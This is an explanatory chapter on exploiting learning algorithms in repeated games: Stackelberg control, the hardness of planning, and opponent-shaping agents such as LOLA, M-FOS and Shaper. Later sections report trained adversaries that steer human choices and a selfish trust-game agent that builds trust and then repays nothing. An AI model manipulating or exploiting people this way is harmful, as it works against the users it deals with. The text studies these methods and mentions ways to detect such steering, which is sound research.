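A controller that knows too little may be unable to exploit a learner, even one with a manipulable rule. In the three-action game, the controller averaged 0.95 per round because it knew the learner's payoffs, how the learner picks its actions, and the number of rounds. It also had to compute a plan, which was easy in such a small game. Real controllers often lack some of this information. An online marketplace, for instance, can see what its sellers charge but usually not what their goods cost them.

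### Unknown payoffs

A controller that doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't calculate its Stackelberg strategy. It could use a no-swap-regret rule itself, since that requires only its own payoffs, but it may earn much less that way. Brown and colleagues show that in games without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomizes), if both players use no-swap-regret rules, at least one of them could almost always earn more in the long run by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

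*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that no method lets a controller find out enough during play to steer every no-regret learner, even if the controller has narrowed the learner's payoffs down to two possibilities. The table shows the two games in the proof, with the proof's small constant set to 0.1.

| Controller's move, learner's move | Controller's payoff | Learner's payoff in Game 1 | Learner's payoff in Game 2 |
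| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

In Game 1, the learner always prefers Right, so the most the controller can earn is 0.1, by playing Bottom. In Game 2, the learner prefers Left against Top and Right against Bottom. If the controller plays Top slightly more than half the time, the learner's best response is Left, and the controller earns almost 0.5.

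Suppose the learner plays Right in every round of either game. The controller has to play Bottom almost always to earn its 0.1 in Game 1. It sees the same replies in Game 2, so it plays Bottom there too and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5. The learner has no regret, because Right is the best response to Bottom. It also gains from hiding its preferences, since it earns 1 per round instead of the roughly 0.5 it would get against the controller's Stackelberg strategy.

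The controller could test the learner by playing Top for a while. But if the test takes up only a tiny share of the game, the learner can ignore it and still have low regret. A longer test would lower the controller's payoff too much in Game 1. To keep its no-regret guarantee against other opponents, the learner tracks how far the controller has fallen short of 0.1 per round, and it switches to a standard no-regret rule if the shortfall becomes too large.

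The learner's threshold in this proof depends on how much testing the controller does, so each controller faces a learner designed to defeat it. The theorem doesn't imply that payoffs are this hard to infer when the learner uses a standard algorithm such as multiplicative weights.

### Reading payoffs from behavior

A controller only needs to know which of the learner's replies is best against each of its own mixes, not the learner's exact payoffs. The best replies stay the same if all the learner's payoffs are doubled, or if the learner gets a bonus that doesn't depend on what it plays. A rough estimate of the payoffs is enough if the controller leaves a safety margin, as it did by playing Down 51% of the time in Conitzer's game. Zhang and colleagues show that a controller can approach its Stackelberg value by first estimating the payoffs and then committing to a cautious strategy, as long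 as the share of the game spent on estimation shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of learner for which this works. One has two actions and always shifts toward whichever would have been better in the previous round. The controller can see from the direction of the shift which action is the better reply to the mix it just played. If the controller also has two actions, it can repeatedly halve the range of possible mixes to find the one at which the learner's preference changes. Ten tests narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a similar method works when the learner has more than two actions.

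The other kind uses mirror ascent, a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Here the controller must know the learning rate and the form of the rule, and it must see the learner's probabilities as well as its moves. Suppose a multiplicative-weights learner multiplies each action's weight by e to the power of 0.1 times its payoff. If the controller plays Top once and the odds of Left over Right rise from 1 to 1.105, Left's payoff must have been 1 higher than Right's, so the controller is in Game 2. In Game 1 the odds would have fallen to 0.99. The learner can add noise to its updates to hide its payoffs, but the controller can average out the noise by repeating the test.

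Even with good estimates, a wider safety margin lowers the controller's payoff in every round, while a narrower one lets the learner play the wrong reply for longer. If the learner's total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the controller's total shortfall under the best margin grows roughly as T^(3/4). Zhang and colleagues show that this rate is essentially the best possible.

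### How many rounds it takes

Brown and colleagues study how long a controller needs to find a strategy that earns almost its Stackelberg value. Their controller plays one mix of actions until the learner settles on a reply, and then tries another. Earlier researchers had found methods that need only a moderate number of such tests, as long as each reply that is best against some mix is best against a reasonable share of them. But each test takes longer when the learner reacts more slowly.

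Some learners, such as online gradient descent (a common form of mirror ascent), have low regret over every long stretch of the game, not just over the whole game. Such a learner must react soon after the controller changes its mix, so the number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of tests.

A mean-based learner gives old rounds as much weight as new ones, so it reacts more and more slowly. After 500 rounds each of Top and Bottom in the three-action game, the controller would have to play Top for 9,500 more rounds before the learner returned to Left.

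Brown and colleagues use this to prove that finding the Stackelberg strategy can take exponentially long. In their games, the learner has a best reply to each of the controller's actions, and one of these pairs gives the controller its Stackelberg value. The learner also has safe actions that do fairly well against several of the controller's actions but earn the controller nothing. A mean-based learner plays a safe action unless one of the controller's actions dominates the whole history. To test an action, the controller must therefore play it until the history has grown by a constant factor. If the history had to double with each test, a controller with 30 actions would need about a billion rounds.

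Against any no-swap-regret learner in the same games, the controller needs a number of rounds that is only polynomial in the number of its actions. Such a learner can't keep playing a safe action long after that action stops being the best reply, because its swap regret would build up. This reverses the ranking in the previous section. A no-swap-regret rule protects the learner from manipulation, but it lets a controller that doesn't know the payoffs reach its Stackelberg value much sooner.

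These findings are compatible with the impossibility proof of Zhang and colleagues because Brown and colleagues assume more about the learner. When they allow exponentially many rounds, they require the learner's regret to be low at every point in the game, not just at the end. The learner that always plays Right doesn't meet this condition, because it can ignore a test that lasts many rounds but takes up only a small fraction of the game.

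### Predictions about the learner

A controller could save time with a model of the learner, perhaps one trained on records of past play. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study two kinds of prediction: a table of the learner's payoffs, and a simulator that predicts the learner's next mixed strategy from any history of play. They measure a prediction's error by how much the controller would lose by choosing its Stackelberg strategy as if the prediction were correct.

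A good simulator removes the exponential delay because the controller can start each test on it with an empty history, whereas the real learner remembers every earlier test. Handina and colleagues prove that, if the simulator achieves low regret quickly, the controller needs only a polynomial number of rounds, including simulated ones, to come within ε plus the simulator's error of the Stackelberg value.

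A prediction that may be wrong is harder to use. The goal is for the controller to earn nearly its Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and to have low regret when it isn't. This is possible when each player has two actions and the learner has low regret over every long stretch of rounds. If the learner is predicted to change its reply when the controller plays Top 70% of the time, the controller can test this by playing Top 69% and 71% of the time. Different replies at those two frequencies would confirm the prediction to within one percentage point.

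However, no method gives both guarantees against every no-regret learner. A controller that must keep its own regret low is itself a learner, and Handina and colleagues construct an opponent that steers such a controller away from the actions it needs for the Stackelberg outcome. Verifying a prediction can also take as long as finding the strategy without one. In some games, the number of rounds required is at least proportional to the product of the number of controller actions, the number of learner actions, and the length of the stretches over which the learner guarantees low regret. With 10 actions each and stretches of 100 rounds, this product is 10,000.

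Handina and colleagues therefore propose a more modest goal. The controller acts on a prediction of the learner's payoffs, checks the results, and returns to a no-regret rule if they are poor. Against a learner with low regret over every long stretch of play, the controller does at least as well as in some outcome that two no-regret players could have reached, and sometimes better. In their simulated game between park rangers and elephant poachers, the rangers benefited from correct predictions of the poachers' payoffs and returned to the no-regret rule when the predictions were wrong.

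### Finding the best plan

A controller that knows the learner's payoffs and exact learning rule still has to choose a sequence of moves. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are 2^1000 possible sequences, too many to try. A series of results shows that no fast method for choosing among them works in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

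In 2024, Assos and colleagues proved this for a learner that uses fictitious play. They showed that a fast planner could solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which means deciding whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. Their result still leaves a lot of room for good plans, because it only rules out quickly telling a best total of T from one of T − 1, a difference a controller might not notice. Fictitious play is also not a no-regret rule.

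Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They prove that, unless P = NP, no fast planner facing a learner that uses multiplicative weights can guarantee a total within cT of the best, for some constant c greater than 0, so the controller's shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The proof starts from a version of the traveling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2. Under the same assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within 0.18% of the shortest, but a good enough plan for the controller in their game would give such a tour.

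*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (October 2026) extends the result to all mean-based learners that react quickly enough to differences in total payoff. It also lets the controller randomize in every round, but still compares the controller with the best plan that doesn't randomize. The proof uses the independent set problem, which is to choose as many vertices of a network as possible so that no two are neighbors.

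In the game, the controller has a setup action, plus an "activate" and a "harvest" action for each vertex. The learner has a neutral action whose payoff is always 0, a "reward" action for each vertex, and several alarm actions. The controller earns a point only when it harvests a vertex while the learner is playing that vertex's reward action. Activating a vertex raises the learner's total for its reward action by 1, and harvesting lowers it by 1. Activating also raises the alarm total for every edge that touches the vertex, but harvesting doesn't lower those totals.

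This example uses a network of three vertices in a row, A–B–C, in which A and C are not neighbors. The table shows a plan for a 900-round game against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total. The middle columns give the learner's totals at the end of each phase.

| Phase | Rounds | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Alarm A–B | Alarm B–C | Controller earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
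| Setup | 300 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −150 | −150 | 0 |
| Activate A | 150 | 50 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 | 0 |
| Harvest A | 50 | 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | −150 | 50 |
| Activate C | 150 | 0 | −100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harvest C | 50 | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The controller earns 100 points and has 200 rounds left. Activating B instead of C would have raised the total for B's reward action to 50 and the total for the A–B alarm to 150, so the learner would have played the alarm and the controller would have earned nothing from B. More setup would bring the alarm's total back below that of B's reward action, but this would take over 600 rounds, and only 250 would remain.

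The controller can't earn more by activating A for longer, either. Each vertex has its own alarm, which ends this phase 50 points below the vertex's reward action. Activating A for longer raises both equally, so 50 rounds of harvesting are still enough to close the gap.

The controller thus earns about 50 points for each vertex it harvests, as long as no two are neighbors. To find the most profitable plan of this kind, it must find the largest independent set. Randomizing doesn't help, because even fractional action counts can be converted into an independent set, and that set is always large when the plan's payoff is high.

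Even a rough solution to the independent set problem is hard to compute. Irit Dinur and Samuel Safra proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish certain networks with a large independent set from others whose largest set is at least 128 times smaller. A fast planner that always came close enough to the best total could distinguish them. The loss per round that the theorem rules out is a quarter of what the activate-and-harvest plan earns in the networks with a large set.

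This difficulty doesn't arise in zero-sum games, because the controller doesn't have to plan ahead. If it best-responds to the learner's current mix in every round, its total payoff falls short of the best plan's by at most the learner's total regret. Assos and colleagues show that when the learner uses a continuously updating version of multiplicative weights in these games, the best plan is to play a single fixed mix, which a computer can find quickly.

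### Profit without the best plan

The hardness results describe worst cases. They use games built to be difficult and require the number of actions to grow with the number of rounds. The October 2026 paper also relies on exact payoffs and leaves open whether small random changes to them would make planning easier. Planning is easy in many games with more structure. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman list fast methods for certain auctions and contracts, for games with two actions per player, and for learners with a short memory.

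A controller also doesn't need the best plan to profit. In the three-action game, a simple two-step plan came close to the upper limit for any plan. If the controller knows the payoffs, it can quickly compute its Stackelberg strategy in any game by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions. Controllers can also improve by trial and error without a model of the learner, as the trained agents in the next section do.

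People can exploit learning algorithms with even less information. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues ran a large internet experiment in which people played against computers that used one of five learning rules: best response to the last round, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The players didn't know which rule they faced. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) describes the game against the best-response program as a repeated Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

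A numerical example shows how a firm can exploit the best-response rule. Suppose the price is 109 minus total output, but never below zero, and each unit costs 1 to make. The controller can produce the same amount in every round or repeat a cycle of four amounts.

| Controller's output | Learner's output | Controller's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 (Nash equilibrium) | 36 | 1,296 |
| 54 (Stackelberg strategy) | 27 | 1,458 |
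| 108, 70, 54, 42, repeated | 33, 0, 19, 27 | 1,520 |

In the first round of the cycle, the controller floods the market and loses 108. In the next round, the learner responds by producing nothing, and the controller earns 2,660.

Duersch and colleagues found that people often tried to influence the algorithm in this forward-looking way. They earned more than every type of program except imitation, frequently by producing large amounts, as a Stackelberg leader would. They earned the most against reinforcement learning.

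An imitator is hard to exploit in this game because the firm that produces more also earns more, as long as the price is above cost. In the numerical example, a controller that produces 54 against an imitator's 36 earns 972 to the imitator's 648. The imitator then also produces 54, and both earn nothing. If the controller cuts its output to 27, the imitator earns more than the controller and has no reason to copy the cut.

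People sometimes use this kind of influence to help the other player. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* also cites an experiment by Hyndman and colleagues in which some participants guided their opponents to a Nash equilibrium. Hyndman and colleagues concluded that what people try to teach depends on the context, and that their willingness to teach depends on what they stand to gain.

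## Agents trained to shape other learners

A controller that can't compute a plan in advance may still find one by trial and error. In what machine-learning researchers call opponent shaping, they train an agent this way to influence how other agents' strategies change as they learn. The "opponent" can also be a partner. In most experiments, the other agent is a naive learner, which treats the controller as a fixed part of its environment and adjusts its own strategy in small steps to raise its payoff.

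### Predicting a learner and shaping it

Most work on shaping uses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The security level and the Stackelberg value are both −2.

Suppose the controller cooperates 90% of the time after the learner cooperates and 30% of the time after the learner defects, and the learner cooperates half the time. A controller that only models its opponent estimates this 50% rate from past moves, and its best response is to defect in every round.

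A more careful controller also predicts how the learner is about to change. The controller's reciprocity is 0.6, above the threshold of 1/2 that Wolfe and Plotkin's condition gives for these payoffs, so the learner will cooperate more, say 60% of the time. But the best response to that level of cooperation is still to defect in every round.

A shaping controller takes into account that its own strategy causes the learner's strategy to change. The learner moves toward cooperation only because the controller rewards cooperation, and it would move toward defection if the controller stopped doing so.

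### LOLA: looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a learning rule called LOLA. Let θ¹ stand for the numbers that define the controller's strategy and θ² for those that define the learner's. Their long-run payoffs, V¹ and V², depend on both. A naive learner changes its strategy by

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²),

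where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ² (the direction of steepest increase) and η is the step size.

A naive controller would do the same with its own payoff. A LOLA controller instead tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its payoff after the learner's next step. For small steps, this is approximately

V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The controller substitutes the learner's step into this expression and differentiates with respect to θ¹, treating the last factor as a constant. With δ as its own step size, it changes its strategy by

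Δθ¹ = δ [ ∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V² ].

The first term is the naive step. The second is the product of how much the controller gains when the learner's strategy changes and how much the controller's strategy alters the direction of that change.

In the example, the controller's strategy has two parts: a base rate of cooperation q = 0.3 and a reciprocity r = 0.6, which it adds after the learner cooperates. If the learner cooperates with probability y, the controller cooperates with probability q + ry, so

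V¹ = 2y − (q + ry) − 2 and V² = 2(q + ry) − y − 2.

Raising r lowers the controller's payoff by y, or 0.5, per unit, so a naive controller reduces r. The LOLA correction is η × (2 − r) × 2, which is 1.4 when η is 0.5. This brings the total to +0.9, so the LOLA controller raises r. The correction for q is zero because cooperating regardless of what the learner does gives the learner no reason to cooperate. The controller therefore lowers q, and the two changes move it toward tit-for-tat.

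LOLA requires the learner's payoffs, current strategy, learning rule and step size. It also assumes that the learner is naive, and it considers only the learner's next update. If η were 0.1 in the example, the correction would shrink to 0.28 and the controller would lower r, just as a naive one does. Many small steps toward cooperation might be worth as much as a few large ones, but LOLA counts only the next step.

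Foerster and colleagues found that two naive learners ended up with −1.99 each, close to mutual defection. A LOLA agent facing a naive learner got −1.28 and the learner got −1.54. The controller outscored the learner and beat its own Stackelberg value, but the learner also did much better than it would have against another naive learner. (Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.)

The agent can also estimate the other player's strategy from its moves. Foerster and colleagues tested this in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect colored coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. Two LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own color about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the parameters, the share fell to about 60%.

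### M-FOS: a game over games

To look further ahead, the M-FOS method from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats shaping as a separate game played on top of the original one. In each move of this larger game, the controller chooses a strategy for a whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The state is the pair of strategies the two players used in the last episode, and the reward is the controller's payoff from the new episode.

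In training, both players start with random strategies and play an episode. The learner then takes one step to improve its strategy, while the controller's neural network takes both old strategies as input and outputs the controller's next one. After 100 updates, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the controller's total payoff, and the process starts over with a new learner. This method doesn't require a formula for how the learner learns, because the effects of learning appear in the next state. Deng and colleagues' controller solved a similar problem with the learner's running totals as the state, but it required a rule for how those totals determined the learner's next action.

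Lu and colleagues trained the network separately with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates the best networks found so far. For each opponent, they reported the better result as their main one and gave both in the appendix.

| Other player | Training method | M-FOS's payoff | Other player's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
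| Naive learner | PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Naive learner | Genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| LOLA | PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 |

M-FOS did far better against the naive learner than LOLA had. Payoffs of −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the learner imply that the learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. The result against LOLA was more surprising, because Foerster and colleagues had found that an agent gained nothing by anticipating LOLA's updates. Both results depended on the training method. When trained with PPO, M-FOS earned little more against LOLA than it would have from mutual cooperation, and when trained with the genetic algorithm, it left the naive learner above its security level.

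### Pushing a naive learner below its security level

A fixed extortioner always leaves the other player with at least its security level, which is −2 here. M-FOS pushed the naive learner below that by changing its strategy between episodes. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection.

A simplified version of this cycle shows what causes the learner's loss. The controller alternates between constant defection and tit-for-tat, and the learner's probability of cooperating changes by 20 percentage points after each episode.

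| Controller's strategy | Learner cooperates | Controller's payoff | Learner's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 90% | −0.2 | −2.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 70% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Average | 80% | −0.75 | −2.1 |

The controller alternates between episodes of defection and tit-for-tat, and the learner always adapts one episode late. It therefore cooperates more when the controller is defecting and less when the controller is playing tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation. With steps a tenth as large, the learner would average −2.01.

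To check this explanation, Lu and colleagues removed the delay. They trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees the controller's next strategy and takes a thousand improvement steps before the episode begins, so alternating no longer works. The controller still averaged −0.71, about what a fixed extortioner with a factor of 3 would earn from a learner that always cooperates. The two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line, as they do under extortion, although nobody had programmed the controller to extort.

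The same method produces cooperation if the controller has a different goal. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article about M-FOS, reports that a controller trained to maximize the average of both players' payoffs led every opponent tested to full mutual cooperation.

In the game of chicken, the order of moves limited what M-FOS could do. Two drivers head toward each other. A driver who goes straight takes 1 point from one who swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA tends to go straight after its first update, so M-FOS, which started from a random strategy, had to swerve and averaged −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its initial strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

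### Shaper: one network with a longer memory

M-FOS can take the other player's strategy as input only when that strategy consists of a few numbers. In larger games it uses two networks. One summarizes the last episode for the other, which plays the next episode. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replaced these with a single network called Shaper in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when it starts playing a new learner. Shaper can therefore react to individual moves and track how the learner has changed over many episodes.

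In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, Shaper averaged −0.1 against naive learners, which averaged −2.8. These scores are close to the 0 and −3 that a constant defector and a constant cooperator would get against each other. In the same test, M-FOS averaged −0.6 and the learners averaged −2.3. The Good Shepherd, a simpler method that doesn't carry memory between episodes, averaged −1.0 and the learners averaged −1.3.

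Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper against a learner that stops learning after two episodes. Shaper detected the change and switched from shaping to exploiting. It defected whether the learner had stopped while cooperating or while defecting. It averaged −0.8 in this test, compared with −1.25 when the researchers erased its memory between episodes.

The results were very different in a larger game, where agents walk around a grid and collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two agents interact, the tokens each has collected determine how likely it is to cooperate. Pairs of naive learners earned about 5.6 points each per episode. When Shaper played with a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.4 and the learner 21.5. Shaper did this by quickly picking up most of the tokens, especially the "defect" ones. The learner was left with mostly "cooperate" tokens, which earned it points, so it learned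 to prefer them.

Controlling what a learner can try is a powerful way to shape it, but it can make a method look better than it is. In the Coin Game, a trained controller could take every coin before a beginner reached it. The controller then scored well without teaching the beginner anything, because the beginner never learned to play. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a new learner can still learn against a fully trained opponent.

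### Adversaries trained on models of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an adversary against a simulation of human players, because training it directly on people would have taken far too many games. They first fitted a neural network to records of people's choices in a task, so that it could predict the next choice from the history. They then used reinforcement learning to train the adversary against this network, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

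In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and found out after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to make people prefer one target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 trials, so it couldn't just reward the target more often. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time.

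The adversary steered people toward a target square by timing its rewards. It began with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person had settled there, it assigned rewards to the other square, where the person was unlikely to see them. It added more rewards to the target whenever the person strayed.

Each adversary worked better against the kind of learner it was trained on. The adversary trained on human data got simulated people to choose the target 76% of the time, but got Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to choose it only 55% of the time. An adversary trained against Q-learning got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but simulated people only 58% of the time.

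A second task tested attention more than learning. People had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, without seeing how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced its schedule made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a repeated game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and chose how many to invest. The experimenters tripled the investment and gave it to the trained agent, which decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one agent to earn as much as possible and another to equalize the two players' total earnings.

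The selfish agent returned a lot at first, especially after small investments. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair agent, which also built trust early but later matched its repayments to the investments. For example, if a person invested 10 units, the fair agent received 30 and returned about a third, so both finished the round with about 20. The gap between the person's and the agent's earnings was smaller with the fair agent than with the selfish agent or with random repayments.

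The two agents used the same method on people who tended to invest more after a generous repayment, and differed only in their goals. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* later used the choice and trust tasks to test language models.

Some people are harder to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to people's behavior under adversarial rewards in the first two tasks. They found that 36% of people resisted the manipulation, and that their behavior beforehand predicted susceptibility (a correlation of −0.60). They propose detecting such steering by fitting a network of this kind to each user's records and flagging unusual shifts in how the user responds to missing a reward.

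### What the results depend on

In the experiments with M-FOS and Shaper, the controller could practice on one fresh learner after another, an advantage it would rarely have outside a simulation. Its mistakes in early encounters had no lasting consequences, because the next learner had no memory of them. A company that negotiates with the same supplier for years can't start over like this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article raises a related concern about self-driving cars, for which training episodes on real roads could be deadly.

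The training needed also grows quickly with the size of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that remembers one round consists of five probabilities: one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the last round. If each probability can take only ten values, there are already 10 billion pairs of strategies. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, studied a simplified M-FOS that divides strategies into a grid like this. They proved an upper limit on the number of training samples it needs to find a nearly optimal way to shape a naive learner, and this limit grows exponentially with the number of situations, actions and agents in the underlying game. An upper limit doesn't rule out faster methods, but the number of samples needed also grew exponentially in their experiments with matching pennies.

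One way around this is to build reciprocity into the learning rule instead of searching for it. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method that does this for games with more than two agents and incomplete information. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than what the agent would expect on average. If an agent's recent results have been better than expected, the method gives it extra credit for actions that help another agent, and if they have been worse, it gives extra credit for actions that hurt the other agent.

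Later methods also need less information about the other player. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the information several methods use after training.

| Method | What it uses during play |
| --- | --- |
| LOLA | The other player's strategy (or an estimate), payoffs and learning rule |
| M-FOS, in small games | The other player's strategy |
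| Shaper | Its own history of play |
| DUOS | Its own history of play and its own payoffs |

DUOS, the paper's own method, trains a rule for changing a strategy rather than a network that plays the game. After each match of 20 rounds, the rule adjusts the controller's probability of cooperating in each situation, based on how often each situation came up, what the other player did in it and what the controller earned.

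In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS started from a random strategy against a naive learner. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the first match. The learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation came from the way DUOS's strategy changed over time, not from the final strategy alone. The learner also learned faster than any that DUOS had trained against.

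DUOS did not shape other learners in the Coin Game, where its rule was almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues suggest the rule's form was too restrictive for that game. They also tried to reproduce earlier methods before comparing them with their own. M-FOS passed their checks, Shaper fell slightly short in the prisoner's dilemma, and they left out Advantage Alignment because it did not pass.

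All these controllers profit most from a learner that does not account for being shaped. M-FOS's best-responding opponent responds optimally to the controller's next strategy, but it never rejects a bad deal to get a better one later. Students in Kiel and Hamburg who played against extortionate programs showed that people sometimes do this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article lists shaping people as an open problem for M-FOS.

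An agent can also prepare for manipulation during its own training. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained exploiters against the current version of DUOS and then continued training DUOS against them. After six rounds, DUOS's exploitability in matching pennies had fallen from 0.376 to 0.144, and both M-FOS and Shaper gained less against it.

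## When mutual shaping produces cooperation, and when it does not

A controller that faces a naive learner can usually take the larger share. When both players are controllers, each tries to influence the other, and the outcome depends heavily on the game. Lu and colleagues found that two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation. Two LOLA agents came close, with −1.09. But in chicken, where a crash gives each driver −100, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

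*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) argues that the cooperation arises because extortion is the best play against a naive learner, but two extortioners that meet push each other toward cooperation. When controllers train in a population that also contains naive learners, the naive learners give them a reason to learn extortion, and their encounters with each other push them from extortion to cooperation.

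### From defection to extortion

Meulemans and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma as Lu and colleagues but add 2 to every payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. Strategies again depend only on the previous round, so each consists of five probabilities of cooperating. Because a formula gives the long-run payoffs exactly, the controller can follow a naive learner through a series of learning steps, add up its own payoffs, and adjust its strategy to raise the total.

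Suppose the controller starts by always defecting. The learner then has no reason to cooperate, and the controller earns 0. The calculation shows that the only one of the five probabilities worth raising at this point is the controller's chance of cooperating after a round in which the learner cooperated and the controller defected. Raising it gives the learner its first reward for cooperating.

From there, the controllers learned to extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that Press and Dyson's formula for extortion fit 64 trained strategies well, but not random ones. The fit was not exact, partly because these controllers maximize their payoff over the whole learning period, so they gain from teaching quickly.

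However, extortion is only approximately the best play. These controllers had to keep one strategy while the learner adapted. M-FOS earned more than a typical extortioner by changing its strategy between episodes.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues next paired two controllers that had learned to extort naive learners. Both became cooperative as they kept training against each other.

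Wolfe and Plotkin's learner, which adjusts its responses in small steps, helps to show why. Suppose two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, and each responds only to the other's last move. Each returns a cooperation with probability 5/7 and never cooperates after a defection, so at first they hold each other to mutual defection. But each also faces an opponent whose reciprocity is 5/7. That is above the threshold of 1/2 for these payoffs, so each can earn more by cooperating more. If both improve their strategies at the same pace, they pass through these stages:

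| Stage | Cooperates after a cooperation | Cooperates after a defection | Reciprocity | Share of rounds in which each cooperates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 71% | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| Halfway | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 50% |
| End | 100% | 29% | 0.71 | 100% |

Early on, the players mostly become more forgiving, because they almost always see defection. This lowers their reciprocity and weakens the incentive they give each other to cooperate. Once cooperation is common, they mostly become more reliable in returning it, and their reciprocity recovers. Reciprocity never falls below about 0.60, so each player benefits from cooperating more throughout the process.

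Harsher extortioners reach less cooperation in this simple model. With an extortion factor of 10, their reciprocity drops to 1/2 when each cooperates in only about 16% of rounds, and neither gains by cooperating more. Two players that start with a reciprocity below 1/2 push each other toward defection. Practice against naive learners matters because it gives the controllers enough reciprocity to start pushing each other toward cooperation.

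### Why the population has to be mixed

A controller that meets only naive learners keeps extorting them. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up entirely of controllers stayed in mutual defection. A controller learns the value of rewarding cooperation from games in which its opponent adapts to the reward. Other controllers change their strategies no faster than it does, so they do not adapt during the games from which it learns.

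In groups that mixed controllers with naive learners, the controllers typically learned to cooperate with each other. Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in these groups because a defector would gain by starting to shape the naive learners. Mutual tit-for-tat isn't one either, because a slightly different strategy teaches naive learners faster. In the experiments, the strategies that replaced tit-for-tat still cooperated fully with each other.

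Controllers that started out defecting almost all the time learned to cooperate in two stages. They soon learned to shape naive learners, but they kept defecting in the opening round because shaping gave them no reason to stop. As they began to reward each other's cooperation, cooperating in that round became worthwhile, and their payoffs against each other rose sharply.

This also explains why two earlier methods succeeded. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents, so the agents faced both pressures in turn. LOLA combines the two pressures because it predicts naive learning steps that start from the opponent's actual strategy. After one or two steps, the predicted opponent is still much like the real one, which is itself trying to extort, but after 20 steps it has already given in, and only the incentive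 to extort remains.

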